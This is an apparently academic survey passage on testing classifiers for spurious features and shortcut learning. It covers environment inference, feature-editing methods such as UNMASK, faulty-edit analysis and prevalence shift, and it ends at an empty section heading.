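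Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, reports that EIIL did better on the Colored MNIST test environment than IRM with the real environment labels. It also improved accuracy for the worst-off group on CivilComments. But its success depends on which feature the reference model has learned. When Creager varied the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST, EIIL matched or beat IRM with more than 20% flipped, where colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. With less than 10% flipped, shape was more predictive, and EIIL failed while ordinary training did well. FMI has the same weakness, because both methods try to remove whatever the first model has learned.

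Bao and Barzilay's *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) instead seeks to divide a dataset into a training part and a test part so that a model trained on the first does as badly as possible on the second. One network, the splitter, proposes a division, and a second, the predictor, trains on the training part and makes predictions for the test part. The splitter then learns to move the examples that the predictor got right out of the test part, and the cycle repeats. To avoid trivial splits, such as putting all the cows in the test part, the method keeps the sizes of the two parts near a fixed ratio and gives both a similar mix of labels.

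#### Any imperfect classifier can be made to fail

Both methods use the model's errors to assign examples to environments. The simplest version puts every example the model gets right in one environment and every example it gets wrong in the other. If the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, this split also maximizes EIIL's objective. The model is then 100% accurate in one environment and 0% accurate in the other, which is the largest change possible.

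When an environment is made from a classifier's errors, the test rejects whatever feature the classifier has learned, unless it makes no errors. A classifier that uses only shape gets 75% of Colored MNIST images right in training and none in the environment made from its errors. For 200 images from that environment, the one-sample chi-square statistic is 600. For a classifier that uses only colour, it is 1,800. Both are far above the threshold of 3.84, so the test rejects shape, the true feature, as well as colour, the shortcut.

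Learning to Split is less direct, since the predictor has to fail on examples it hasn't trained on, but random label flips can still lead to a misleading split. If the splitter puts correctly labeled digits in the training part and digits with flipped labels in the test part, a predictor that has learned the shapes perfectly will get every test example wrong. The restrictions on the split's size and label mix don't prevent this.

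Researchers still construct environments from training data, and some now check the results. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) requires that the inputs carry information about which environment an example belongs to. It measures this as mutual information, which is zero when two variables are independent, and sets a minimum of 0.05 nats for the most informative single input variable. Its environments scored between 0.396 and 0.626. It also checks that the environment adds little information about the label beyond what a model can predict from the inputs.

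The first check would reject the split by the shape classifier's errors, because you can't tell from an image whether someone flipped its label. But it would also reject the split by the colour classifier's errors, which is the useful one. The colour classifier is right 90% of the time for both red and green images, and for both groups of digits, so neither colour nor shape alone shows which environment an image belongs to. An environment can also pass the check easily without changing the shortcut's relation to the label, as the second hospital with the different scanner would.

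### Why the training data cannot settle the matter

Better search methods can't fully solve this problem. Lin and colleagues proved in *ZIN* (2022) that, without environment labels, no method can in general identify the stable features from the training data unless it has further assumptions or information. Two causal models can produce exactly the same training distribution but have different stable features.

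For example, suppose the Colored MNIST training data mix images from two years in equal numbers, and nobody has recorded the year. The labels are equally common, and shape and colour are independent given the label. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label in two possible worlds.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A: shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
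| World A: colour | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| World B: shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| World B: colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

In world A, the label comes from the shape, with 25% of labels flipped, and the colour is spurious. In world B, the label comes from the colour, with 15% flipped, and the shape is spurious. The last column is the same in both worlds, and so is the probability of every combination of shape, colour and label. For example, about 32% of the images in both worlds (0.5 × 0.75 × 0.85) are green digits from 0 to 4 with label 1.

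An algorithm given only the combined data must give the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. EIIL would start with a reference model that uses colour, because colour predicts the label correctly more often, and then look for a model that uses shape. Choosing shape is correct in world A and wrong in world B, and the choice comes entirely from the assumption that ordinary training learns the spurious feature.

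### What information removes the ambiguity?

Recording the year would distinguish these two worlds, because colour changes between years in world A and shape changes in world B. More generally, Lin and colleagues allow the algorithm to use an auxiliary variable, such as the time or place of collection, and give two conditions under which it can identify the stable features:

- Once the true features are known, the auxiliary variable gives no further information about the label.
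- For every spurious feature, some way of grouping the examples by the auxiliary variable changes the feature's relation to the label.

The second condition amounts to requiring that the data already contain a validation environment for each spurious feature. The first requires that the label mechanism stay the same, which a developer can't assume just because the year is known. In a third hypothetical world, the label could come from colour, with annotators flipping 10% of labels in the first year and 20% in the second, while shape agreed with the label 75% of the time in both years. The numbers for each year would match those in world A, but colour would be the true feature. Ruling this out requires knowing how the annotators worked.

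*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) describes two other kinds of information that are sufficient, under its causal assumptions, if the classifier is already optimal in the training environments. One is a set of training environments that together cover every combination of causal and spurious factors. For the X-rays, this would include collapsed lungs without tubes and healthy lungs with them. The other is knowledge of all the transformations that leave the causal features unchanged, such as recolouring a digit, provided the classifier is also optimal on the transformed data. A developer who knows even one such transformation can use it to make an environment that nobody has collected.

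## How can a validation environment be built by intervening on features?

A developer who can edit a suspected feature can build a validation environment by changing that feature in held-out data, instead of looking for a hospital or a year in which its relation to the label differs. For example, the developer can recolour held-out Colored MNIST images from the e = 0.1 environment while keeping their shapes and labels. Choosing each image's colour by coin toss creates a validation environment in which colour is independent of the label, and giving every image the opposite colour creates one in which the relation is reversed.

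Keeping the old labels makes sense if colour has no influence on the label, because a recoloured digit would then have received the same label. But this is an assumption that the edit doesn't test. If the developer replaced the *shapes* at random and kept the labels, P(Y | shape) would change too, and the test would reject the true feature. So the evidence that a feature is spurious depends partly on a judgement that editing the feature shouldn't change the label.

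*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) deliberately includes a bad edit of this kind. In its bird photographs, both the background and a watermark predict the label. The bad edit pastes in a bird of the other class but keeps the old label. Alavi's procedure flagged this edit along with the background and watermark edits because the classifier reacted to all three, so the classifier's reaction alone could not show which edits were legitimate. An audit of 50 of the bird swaps then found that all 50 were faulty, and the procedure discarded the bird-swap edit.

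### A changed label relation and a changed prediction

Editing also lets us measure whether the model's prediction for a particular input changes when Z changes, which a collected environment doesn't allow. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines this formally. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if its prediction f(X(z)) is the same for every z. For example, a model that rates restaurant reviews should give the same answer when "Mexican" replaces "Indian".

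This is a property of the model, whereas a change in P(Y | Z) is a property of the data. A finding of shortcut learning needs both:

- If colour's relation to the label changes but the model's predictions stay the same when the colours change, the data contain a spurious correlation that the model doesn't use.
- If the model's predictions change when Z is edited but P(Y | Z) is stable, Z may be a true feature. A good digit classifier *should* react when a 3 becomes an 8.

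Veitch and colleagues describe a model that predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. Changing the review's sentiment changes the prediction. A negative review can be just as helpful as a positive one, so this looks like a shortcut. But enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. A model invariant to sentiment would have to ignore that detail, even if it helps predict votes in every environment.

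When edits are difficult to make, as with the sentiment of a whole review, ordinary data can still show that a model is not invariant to Z. If the label causes the text, as when a film's rating causes the content of its review, an invariant model's predictions must be independent of Z among examples with the same label. If the text causes the label, and Z and the label share a hidden cause but the examples weren't selected based on them, the predictions must be independent of Z overall. A model that fails the relevant check is not invariant, but a model that passes may not be invariant either.

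The two measurements are linked when a developer tests a model on edited copies of the same images. If no prediction changes, every predicted class contains the same labels as before, so Li and Xie's test can't reject. A rejection therefore means that some edits changed the model's predictions. However, their two-sample chi-square test assumes independent samples, and an image and its edited copy are not independent, so the developer can edit separate held-out images or use a paired test. For a model that uses only colour, assigning colours to 200 images by coin toss would turn about 90 correct predictions into errors and 10 errors into correct predictions. McNemar's test, which compares these two counts, gives (90 − 10)² / 100 = 64, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84.

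### Setting the correlation by design

Colored MNIST has a dial for the correlation because its makers assign the colours. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, do something similar with text, using three different mechanisms:

- **Label-generated.** They insert a token that depends on the label. It agrees with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in another, and never in the test environment.
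- **Confounding.** A hidden coin toss influences the label, and the text contains a feature that copies the coin toss with errors. The error rate is 1% or 10% in training and 100% in the test environment.
- **Selection.** They edit nothing, but choose which examples to include. In 70% or 90% of the training examples, an existing feature of the text agrees with the label. It disagrees in every test example.

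The first two constructions are imperfect interventions because the planted feature still depends on the label or on the hidden coin toss. They don't change the rest of the process. Selection isn't an intervention on any variable, and it may change the true feature's relation to the label, depending on how the spurious feature arose.

In Colored MNIST with e = 0.1, the colour disagrees with the label in 100 of 1,000 images. If we keep only those 100, colour is always wrong. Shape is still right 75% of the time, because the colour was assigned from the final label and gives no further information about the shape once the label is known. Now suppose the colour copied the *shape* instead, with 10% errors. A disagreement between colour and label would then usually mean that the label had been flipped. Of 1,000 images, 225 would have a flipped label and a colour that matches the shape, and 75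 would have the original label and a colour that doesn't. Shape would be right in only 75 of these 300 images, or 25%, so the selected environment would make the true feature look spurious.

Grunenwald and colleagues compared ERM with IRM on three text datasets under all three mechanisms. In all nine cases, IRM was more accurate than ERM in the reversed environment, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training data. The wide range of gains in the reversed environment suggests that planting a shortcut doesn't determine how heavily a model will rely on it.

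### Replacing the background of a photograph

Generative models can now intervene on features of ordinary photographs by repainting part of the image. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses one model to find the object and another to outline it. A diffusion model then repaints everything outside the outline from a prompt such as "lake" or "forest". The method makes four versions of each training image, each with the original's label.

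They use these edited images only for training, but a developer could make a validation environment by applying the same edits to held-out photographs. The kind of intervention depends on how the developer chooses the prompts. Choosing them at random, independently of the label, imitates a stochastic perfect intervention. Using "forest" for every bird imitates an atomic one. Putting waterbirds on land and landbirds on water imitates an imperfect intervention, since the background still depends on the label.

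This approach works only if the generated image follows the prompt. A diffusion model might paint a pond around a duck when the prompt specifies a forest, which would restore some of the correlation between ducks and water. It might also leave artefacts around every object, and the classifier could react to those instead of the new scene.

A placebo edit, such as repainting a forest as a different forest, can help account for editing artefacts. The developer counts only the part of the model's reaction to the real edit that exceeds its reaction to the placebo. In Alavi's tests, the procedure wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits as shortcuts when the comparison edits were simple pixel changes. It confirmed none when the comparison edits were of the same type as the edit being tested, such as another background of the same kind, but Alavi introduced this comparison after seeing the problem.

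Yadav and colleagues report 92.5% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, compared with 70.8% for ERM. This is weak evidence that the edits are good, because their training also uses Sagawa and colleagues' method, which reaches 91.6% in the same comparison without edits.

### Replacing one feature's values

For tables of measurements, an edit can be as simple as replacing one number. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, take a trained model and replace one feature's value with a random draw from a reference environment, leaving the other features as they are. They average the absolute change in the model's output for each of the other environments. The normalised sensitivity ratio is then

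variance of these averages across environments / (mean of these averages)².

A ratio of zero means that the replacement has the same average effect in every environment. Suppose a spurious feature has a standard deviation of 1 in two hospitals, and its mean is 1 unit from the reference in one and 2 units in the other. In a linear model that gives it a weight of 1, the average changes are about 1.40 and 2.10, and the ratio is 0.04. A causal feature with the same distribution in both hospitals would have a ratio of 0. Vlontzos and colleagues prove that, in a linear causal model, the ratio separates causal from spurious features exactly, under conditions that include at least three environments and unequal distances from the reference. If the two hospitals were 1 unit above and 1 unit below the reference, the spurious feature's ratio would also be 0, and the method would miss it.

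Random replacement resembles a stochastic intervention because it makes the feature independent of the other variables, but it changes only the model's input. As Vlontzos and colleagues say, it does not intervene on the process that generated the data. For example, replacing a day's temperature doesn't change that day's humidity or the number of people who cycled.

A more serious limitation is that the calculation doesn't use the labels. For a linear model the weight cancels as well, so the ratio depends only on how the feature's distribution differs between environments. The ratio can't detect a change in P(Y | Z), and it doesn't measure how much the model relies on the feature. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that only the distributions of spurious features change. If patients at one hospital are older and age is a true cause of the outcome, the method will flag age as spurious.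 Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the method only where shifts mostly affect spurious features, for example through differences in equipment.

Their bicycle-hire experiment doesn't fit that condition well. They split two years of data into five environments by month and treat temperature as a causal feature, although its average shifts by 6 to 9 °C between environments. On average, 75% of the seven features that the best versions of the method ranked as most likely to be causal were causal. A random ranking would score 67%, since 8 of the 12 features were causal. On a wine dataset, the method scored 50% to 57%, compared with 55% for a random ranking. The method's perfect scores come from synthetic data that meet its assumptions.

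### UNMASK: removing patterns from text

Ravuru and Srivastava's *UNMASK* is the most complete example of testing by editing. Its main experiment uses natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The last case has the label "neutral". The procedure has five steps:

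1. A language model reads unlabeled training examples and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. One rule checks whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, such as "never" or "didn't".
2. The code runs on 5,000 training examples. A pattern survives if it is significantly associated with a label in 70% of the examples and again in the remaining 30%, after a correction for the number of patterns tested. The odds of the label must also be at least 1.5 times as high when the pattern is present.
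3. A screening test looks at examples where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong. The classifier must choose that label more often there than when the pattern is absent.
4. A language model makes a small edit that removes the pattern and keeps the label. The code checks that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the label. If either check fails, the first model tries again.
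5. A paired t-test compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as confirmed if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the p-value is below 0.01.

Writing the patterns as code is a good choice because you can use the same rule to find the examples, measure the association and verify the edit. But it limits the search to patterns that a short rule can express, which leaves out topic and style, for example.

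The language model proposed 625 patterns, and the statistical steps reduced these to 10. The editing test confirmed 9 of the 10 for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa, two language models that Ravuru and Srivastava had trained on the standard dataset MNLI. The test confirmed the same patterns in three training runs of each model.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change for BERT (points) | Confirmed for |
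|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Word overlap above 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
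| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "is" or similar, then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

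The last pattern has the strongest association with its label but was not confirmed, and Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model need not rely on a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this row is weak evidence for it because only 27 edited pairs were available. The average drop of 7.4 points is larger than the drops for two of the confirmed patterns, and with the same average and spread, about 70 pairs would have been enough for confirmation. The three patterns confirmed only for BERT are better evidence, because RoBERTa's probabilities changed by less than 3 points on the same edits. But 47 to 78 pairs are still too few to show that RoBERTa ignores the patterns completely.

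#### Could faulty edits explain the results?

A human reviewer checked 50 accepted edits from this experiment and 50 from one on toxic comments. The label was still correct in 45 of the first group and 49 of the second. Most of the failures were subtle, such as a contradiction that became neutral when "rarely" replaced "never".

An error rate of 10% could matter. All the edited pairs originally had the associated label, so if an edit changed the true label, a perfect classifier's probability for the original label would fall from near 1 to near 0. If that happened in 10% of pairs, the average would fall by up to 10 points even if the classifier used no shortcut. Four of BERT's nine confirmed patterns have smaller drops than that. For two of the four, RoBERTa is a useful control, because changed labels should have lowered its probabilities too, and they barely fell. For the other two, negation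 in the hypothesis and "never" or "none" in only one sentence, both models' probabilities fell, so faulty edits could explain part of the effect.

#### What the editing test leaves out

Removing a pattern from every example imitates an atomic intervention that sets "pattern present" to false. But the edited pairs can't serve as a validation environment, because all the pairs for a given pattern have the same label. *UNMASK* measures how the model's output changes and relies on language models to classify the pattern as irrelevant to the task.

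For word overlap, this gap is filled by a second dataset, HANS, whose sentence pairs make shared words a poor guide to entailment. BERT's accuracy was about 52% on HANS, compared with roughly 84% on MNLI, so the relation between its predictions and the labels had clearly changed. Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained BERT alongside a small model that saw only the confirmed patterns, using weights to balance the groups. This gives BERT less to gain from learning those patterns. Its accuracy on HANS rose by 12.58 points to 65.0%, with a spread of 4.4 points over three runs. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points.

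The results on toxic comments show why the second measurement is necessary. The editing test confirmed all ten patterns there for both models. Removing derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability for "toxic" by 66.8 points. But people often call a comment toxic because it contains insults, so the drop doesn't show that these terms are a shortcut without evidence that their relation to the label changes somewhere. The case that mentions of religion or race are a shortcut is much stronger, since an identity term doesn't make a comment toxic.

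On two sets of film reviews, the test could check 5 and 8 patterns in BERT, and it confirmed none of them. These patterns were mostly words of praise or criticism, and removing them changed the average probability by less than 1 point. An edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative has to express the criticism in some other way, so the result shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, though it may still use them. The result comes from a single training run. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery steps, without the editing test, on preference data for reward models.

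### How faulty edits can reject a true feature

Automatic editing depends on a validator, usually another model, which accepts or rejects each edit. Alavi studies what happens when it accepts edits that have silently changed the true feature. Suppose the true feature agrees with the label with probability p, and a share d of the accepted edits reverses it while keeping the old label. There are two ways for the feature to agree with the label after editing:

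- The edit left the feature alone, and it agreed before. This has probability p(1 − d).
- The edit reversed the feature, and it disagreed before. This has probability (1 − p)d.

The new agreement is therefore p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d, which is d(2p − 1) lower than p. Alavi uses this formula to analyse training, but it also gives the false-alarm rate of Li and Xie's test.

If 10% of the edits are faulty, the two-sample test can reject a classifier that has learned only the true feature. In Colored MNIST, this classifier's agreement with the label falls from 0.75 to 0.70. With 200 examples of one predicted class from each environment, the test rejects it about 20% of the time, and with 2,000 from each, about 94%. More data makes the problem worse because the faulty edits have changed the feature's relation to the label in the edited set. The test also rejects a more accurate classifier more often.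 If agreement starts at 0.95, it falls to 0.86, and with 200 examples from each environment the test rejects the true feature about 87% of the time.

A human audit lets the developer correct for this. If a reviewer checks 50 random edits and finds no faults, the true share of faulty edits could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. For p = 0.95, that would lower the agreement to about 0.90. The developer should therefore treat agreement as evidence against the feature only if it falls significantly below 0.90. Alternatively, people can relabel the edited images without seeing the old labels, so that a changed shape gets a new label. This costs more, and the annotators must apply the same standards as the original ones.

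### Several shortcuts and partial coverage

Edits usually cover only some of a model's shortcuts. Alavi analyses this with a linear model. The label has two equally common values, and the true feature and several shortcuts are independent given the label. A feature that agrees with the label with probability u in training has weight log(u / (1 − u)). The model's prediction is correct if the total weight of the features that agree with the label is greater than the total weight of those that disagree. Training on edits that randomize a shortcut reduces its weight to zero.

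In one of Alavi's examples, the true feature agrees with the label 80% of the time and has a weight of 1.39. Three shortcuts agree with the label 95%, 88% and 60% of the time, and their weights are 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41. The table gives the totals for inputs whose true feature agrees with the label.

| Shortcuts randomized in training | Total if only the 88% shortcut is reversed | Total if all three are reversed | Tolerable share of faulty edits |
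|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | −3.96 | None |
| 95% | −0.20 | −1.01 | None |
| 95% and 88% | 1.79 | 0.98 | 33% |
| All three | 1.39 | 1.39 | 50% |

Removing the strongest shortcut improves the worst case from −3.96 to −1.01, but it makes the predictions wrong for inputs where only the 88% shortcut is reversed, because the strongest shortcut had outweighed the 88% one. Alavi proves that the accuracy of the worst group never falls as edits cover more shortcuts, although individual groups can get worse. Every prediction in the table is correct once the true feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined, so the edits don't need to cover every shortcut.

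The last column shows the share of faulty edits the retrained model can tolerate before some group fails. The formula is (p − s) / (2p − 1), where s is the probability corresponding to the combined weight of the remaining shortcuts. With only the 60% shortcut left, it gives (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.6, or 33%. The tolerance is smaller when one label is rare. In the experiment with birds and watermarks, Alavi first predicted tolerances of 10% with only the background covered and 50% with both shortcuts covered, but the model failed at much lower shares. Correcting for the rarer class's 21% share of the data lowered the predictions to 3% and 21%, which matched the results. Alavi derived the correction after seeing this failure, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

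Noiseless training data can make a model far more sensitive to faulty edits. If the remaining shortcuts agree with the label in every training example and training continues until the model fits every example, a single faulty edit can stop it from using the true feature. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one faulty edit drove the accuracy of the worst group to zero after 873 training steps. Regularization, which penalizes large weights, restored some tolerance to faulty edits.

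Partial coverage also makes shortcuts harder to detect. When all four features agree with the label, the total in the untreated model above is 6.73. Reversing any one shortcut leaves the total above zero, so the predicted class doesn't change even though the model uses all three shortcuts. In an experiment with eight planted shortcuts, a search based on changed predictions found nothing in three of five runs, while one based on changes in the model's score found all eight. Li and Xie's test uses predicted classes, so it could miss shortcuts in the same way in an environment that changes only one. Comparing scores, or changing several suspected shortcuts at once, should help.

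### A certificate for edited data

Alavi also gives an upper limit on any model's error under the edits. If an edit preserves the label, the model can be wrong on the edited input only if it was already wrong on the original or the edit changed its prediction. Its error on valid edits is therefore at most its ordinary error plus the share of valid edits that change the prediction.

That share isn't directly observable, because the accepted edits include some faulty ones. But if at most a share d of accepted edits is faulty, valid edits make up at least 1 − d of them. Dividing the overall rate of changed predictions by 1 − d therefore gives a safe upper limit:

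error on edited data ≤ ordinary error + (share of accepted edits that change the prediction) / (1 − d).

For example, if the ordinary error is 5%, predictions change on 8% of accepted edits, and d = 10%, the limit is 5% + 8.9%, or 13.9%. The full theorem adds allowances for sampling error and uses a value of d from an audit. It requires data that the developer did not use to train the model or choose the edits.

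The certificate also assumes that the edits that pass validation are representative of all inputs. Suppose a validator accepted edits only for images that the model already misclassified, and the edits never changed its predictions. The model's error on the accepted edits would be 100%, but the formula would give only its ordinary error. The certificate covers individual edits and mixtures of them, so it doesn't apply when two shortcuts change in the same image. It also doesn't cover shortcuts that no edit changes, or the groups where a shortcut is always reversed. In the experiment with birds and watermarks, the limits were 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured errors were 1.6% to 1.8%.

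### Exact and generated edits

Some benchmarks use composite images, so a program can edit them exactly, swapping the background without changing the object's pixels. For other images, a generative model has to make the edit. The table compares worst-group accuracy, in percent, for both kinds of edit in Alavi's experiments, which identified possible shortcuts from the model's mistakes and then retrained the model on the edited images.

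| Dataset | ERM | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermarks | 66.5 | 98.0 | 78.9 |
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 93.5 | 80.0 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 94.1 | 72.0 |
| CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the shortcut) | 44.8 | – | 42.8 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one (dogs and backgrounds) | 55.1 | – | 73.2 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1 | – | 46.5 |

The results with exact edits are an upper limit on what a developer could expect, because the procedure only had to choose from the benchmark's own editing tools, which already included the right ones. Generated edits improved on ERM in five of the six datasets, but did much worse than exact edits on the three datasets where exact edits were available.

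Damage to the object doesn't seem to be the reason, since it affected at most 0.3% of the generated edits. The edits more often failed to change the shortcut. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background, while choosing land or water at random would change it about 50% of the time.

This failure has the opposite effect on Li and Xie's test from a damaged object. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of the original photographs, and edits change the background equally often whether or not it matches. If 43% of the edits succeed, the background matches in 56% of the edited photographs, which is close to chance. If only 14% succeed, it matches in 82%. A classifier that uses only the background would still fail the test with a few hundred images, but one that combines the background with the bird's shape might pass. Developers should therefore measure how often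 the edits changed the suspected feature before relying on a pass.

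## What do a rejection and a pass prove?

Li and Xie conclude that a learned feature is spurious if their test rejects it, and they take a pass to suggest that the feature is causal. Neither conclusion follows from the test alone, although a rejection is much stronger evidence than a pass.

The step from a rejection to "spurious" has four premises:

1. P(Y | Z) really differs between the two environments.
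2. The same mechanism produces the label in both.
3. No hidden variable affects the label.
4. The model has learned either the complete true feature or something that depends on the spurious one.

If the mechanism is the same across environments and there are no hidden causes, P(Y | Z) cannot change when Z is the complete true feature. A real change would then mean the model relies at least partly on the spurious feature.

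Each premise can be false. The change may come from chance, or from a different mix of strong and weak evidence within a predicted class. The labelling may have changed, or the label may have a cause that nobody measured. The model may have learned only part of the true feature, such as the loops in handwritten digits. Even if all four premises hold, "spurious" covers more than most people mean by a shortcut, because Li and Xie's graph requires only that a spurious feature not cause the label. Effects of the label therefore count as spurious too.

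### When a disease becomes rarer

A symptom's relation to a disease can change just because the disease becomes rarer, as with the infections caused by lung cancer. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it, and a model predicts the disease whenever the symptom is present. In a hospital where half the patients have the disease, 90% of those with the symptom have it. In a screening programme where only 10% of people have the disease, 50% of those with the symptom do. If 200 people in the programme have the symptom, a one-sample chi-square test against the hospital's 90% gives a statistic of about 356, far above the rejection threshold of 3.84.

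This rejection is correct by Li and Xie's definition because the symptom is an effect of the disease. But the disease still produces the symptom at the same rate, and doctors would want the model to use it. FMI would be the wrong response because its second model would learn to predict the disease without the symptom.

The check is to compare P(Z | Y), which is how often the symptom appears among people with the disease and among people without it. Here it is 90% and 10% in both places. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, provide separate tests for changes in P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X), where X is the input. They measure each change by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The total change splits in two ways:

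KL(X, Y) = KL(Y | X) + KL(X) = KL(X | Y) + KL(Y).

If X is just the symptom, the total is 0.368. In the first split, 0.146 comes from the change in the probability of the disease given the symptom, and 0.222 from the change in how often the symptom occurs. In the second, all 0.368 comes from the change in how common the disease is, and none from the probability of the symptom given the disease. The change in prevalence therefore explains the whole total, including the change that led to the rejection.

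Maia Polo and colleagues created this situation by changing only the class proportions in two image datasets and a set of product reviews. Their tests found no change in P(X | Y) and detected the change in P(Y | X) except when the proportions had barely moved. The test of P(X | Y) is also more reliable for class labels. It shuffles the environments among examples with the same label, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below its target. The test of P(Y | X) requires a good estimate of that distribution, which is hard to get when the input is an image.

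If prevalence is the whole explanation, the developer can recalibrate the model instead of retraining it. In the hospital, the odds of disease given the symptom are 9 to 1. The prior odds of disease are 1 to 1 in the hospital but 1 to 9 in the screening programme, so the odds given the symptom should be divided by nine. That makes them even, which gives the correct 50%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that a decision threshold tuned at the old prevalence may need to change too. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) sorts shifts in medical images into changes in prevalence, changes in the images, and both, partly because methods that correct for a new scanner fail when the prevalence has changed.

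A stable P(Z | Y) shows that this particular rejection has a harmless explanation, but it does not show that the feature is free of spuriousness. Colour in Colored MNIST, for example, is a shortcut, yet it can fail the test in the same way when only the mix of digits changes.

A changed P(Z | Y) also doesn't prove that the feature is a shortcut. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) describes "presentation disparities", where people in different groups show different signs of the same disease. If the second hospital has more patients from a group that rarely gets the symptom, the symptom will be less common among its sick patients. Comparing the hospitals within each group would reveal this.

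### Causal direction and the relation that should stay stable

Comparing P(Z | Y) is useful for the symptom because the disease causes the symptom, but it can be misleading for a feature that causes the label. Suppose the share of digits from 0 to 4 in Colored MNIST falls from 50% to 20%. These digits still have label 1 in 75% of cases, but they make up a much smaller share of the images with label 1.

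| Feature | What changes | P(Y = 1 given Z) | P(Z given Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit from 0 to 4 (a cause of the label) | Its share falls from 50% to 20% | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.75 → 0.43 |
| Symptom (an effect of the disease) | Prevalence falls from 50% to 10% | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.90 → 0.90 |

Maia Polo and colleagues found the pattern in the first row when they mixed digits from a second collection into MNIST. They detected a change in P(X | Y) but not in P(Y | X), although each of their test samples had only about 300 images.

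To determine the causal direction, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. A dermatologist who rates a photographed mole as "benign" or "suspicious" might have rated an edited photograph differently, so the image causes the label. Editing the photograph would not have changed the result of a biopsy. The same photographs can therefore need different tests depending on where their labels came from. The direction is unclear in some cases, such as a radiologist's report that seems to follow from the X-ray when the radiologist may also have seen the patient's blood tests.

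The direction also explains the independence conditions that Veitch and colleagues set for a model that should ignore some attribute of its input, such as a film's genre when predicting the rating from a review. Because the rating causes the text, any link between the genre and the parts of the text it doesn't influence must go through the rating. The model's predictions should therefore be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating.

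The model's predictions should not be independent of genre overall. Suppose half the reviews are positive, including 80% of those for comedies and 20% of those for horror films. A model that ignores genre and is right 90% of the time will predict "positive" for 74% of the comedies and 26% of the horror films. Forcing these two percentages to be equal would make the model discard correct information about the ratings.

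The expectation reverses when the text causes the label and a hidden cause links the label to the attribute. Predictions should then be independent of the attribute overall, but may depend on it among reviews with the same label. For example, suppose the label is whether a review gets many "helpful" votes, the attribute is whether the review is positive, and book reviews tend to be positive and to get votes easily. A negative review with many votes is then more likely to be about something other than a book, and so to have received its votes because it is well written.

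Veitch and colleagues trained models with a penalty for violating one of the two conditions. On reviews whose text depended on the product's category, penalizing violations of the wrong condition made the model more sensitive to irrelevant edits. The choice of penalty also mattered on MNLI, where annotators wrote sentences to fit an assigned label. Penalizing dependence within each label greatly improved accuracy on the worst group, while penalizing overall dependence did no better than ordinary training.

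P(Y | Z) is therefore the right quantity for Li and Xie's test to compare when the input causes the label. When the label causes the input, P(Y | Z) should be stable only if the label's frequency is also stable, and Veitch and colleagues restrict their guarantees to new environments that meet this condition. A developer can meet it by resampling the new data to restore the label's original frequency. In the screening programme, this raises the probability of disease given the symptom back to 90%. The same correction would be a mistake for Colored MNIST, where the digit causes the label. If digits from 0 to 4 fell to 20% of the images and the developer rebalanced the labels, P(Y = 1 | digit 0–4) would rise from 0.75 to 0.85, and the test could reject the true feature.

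### When annotators change the rule

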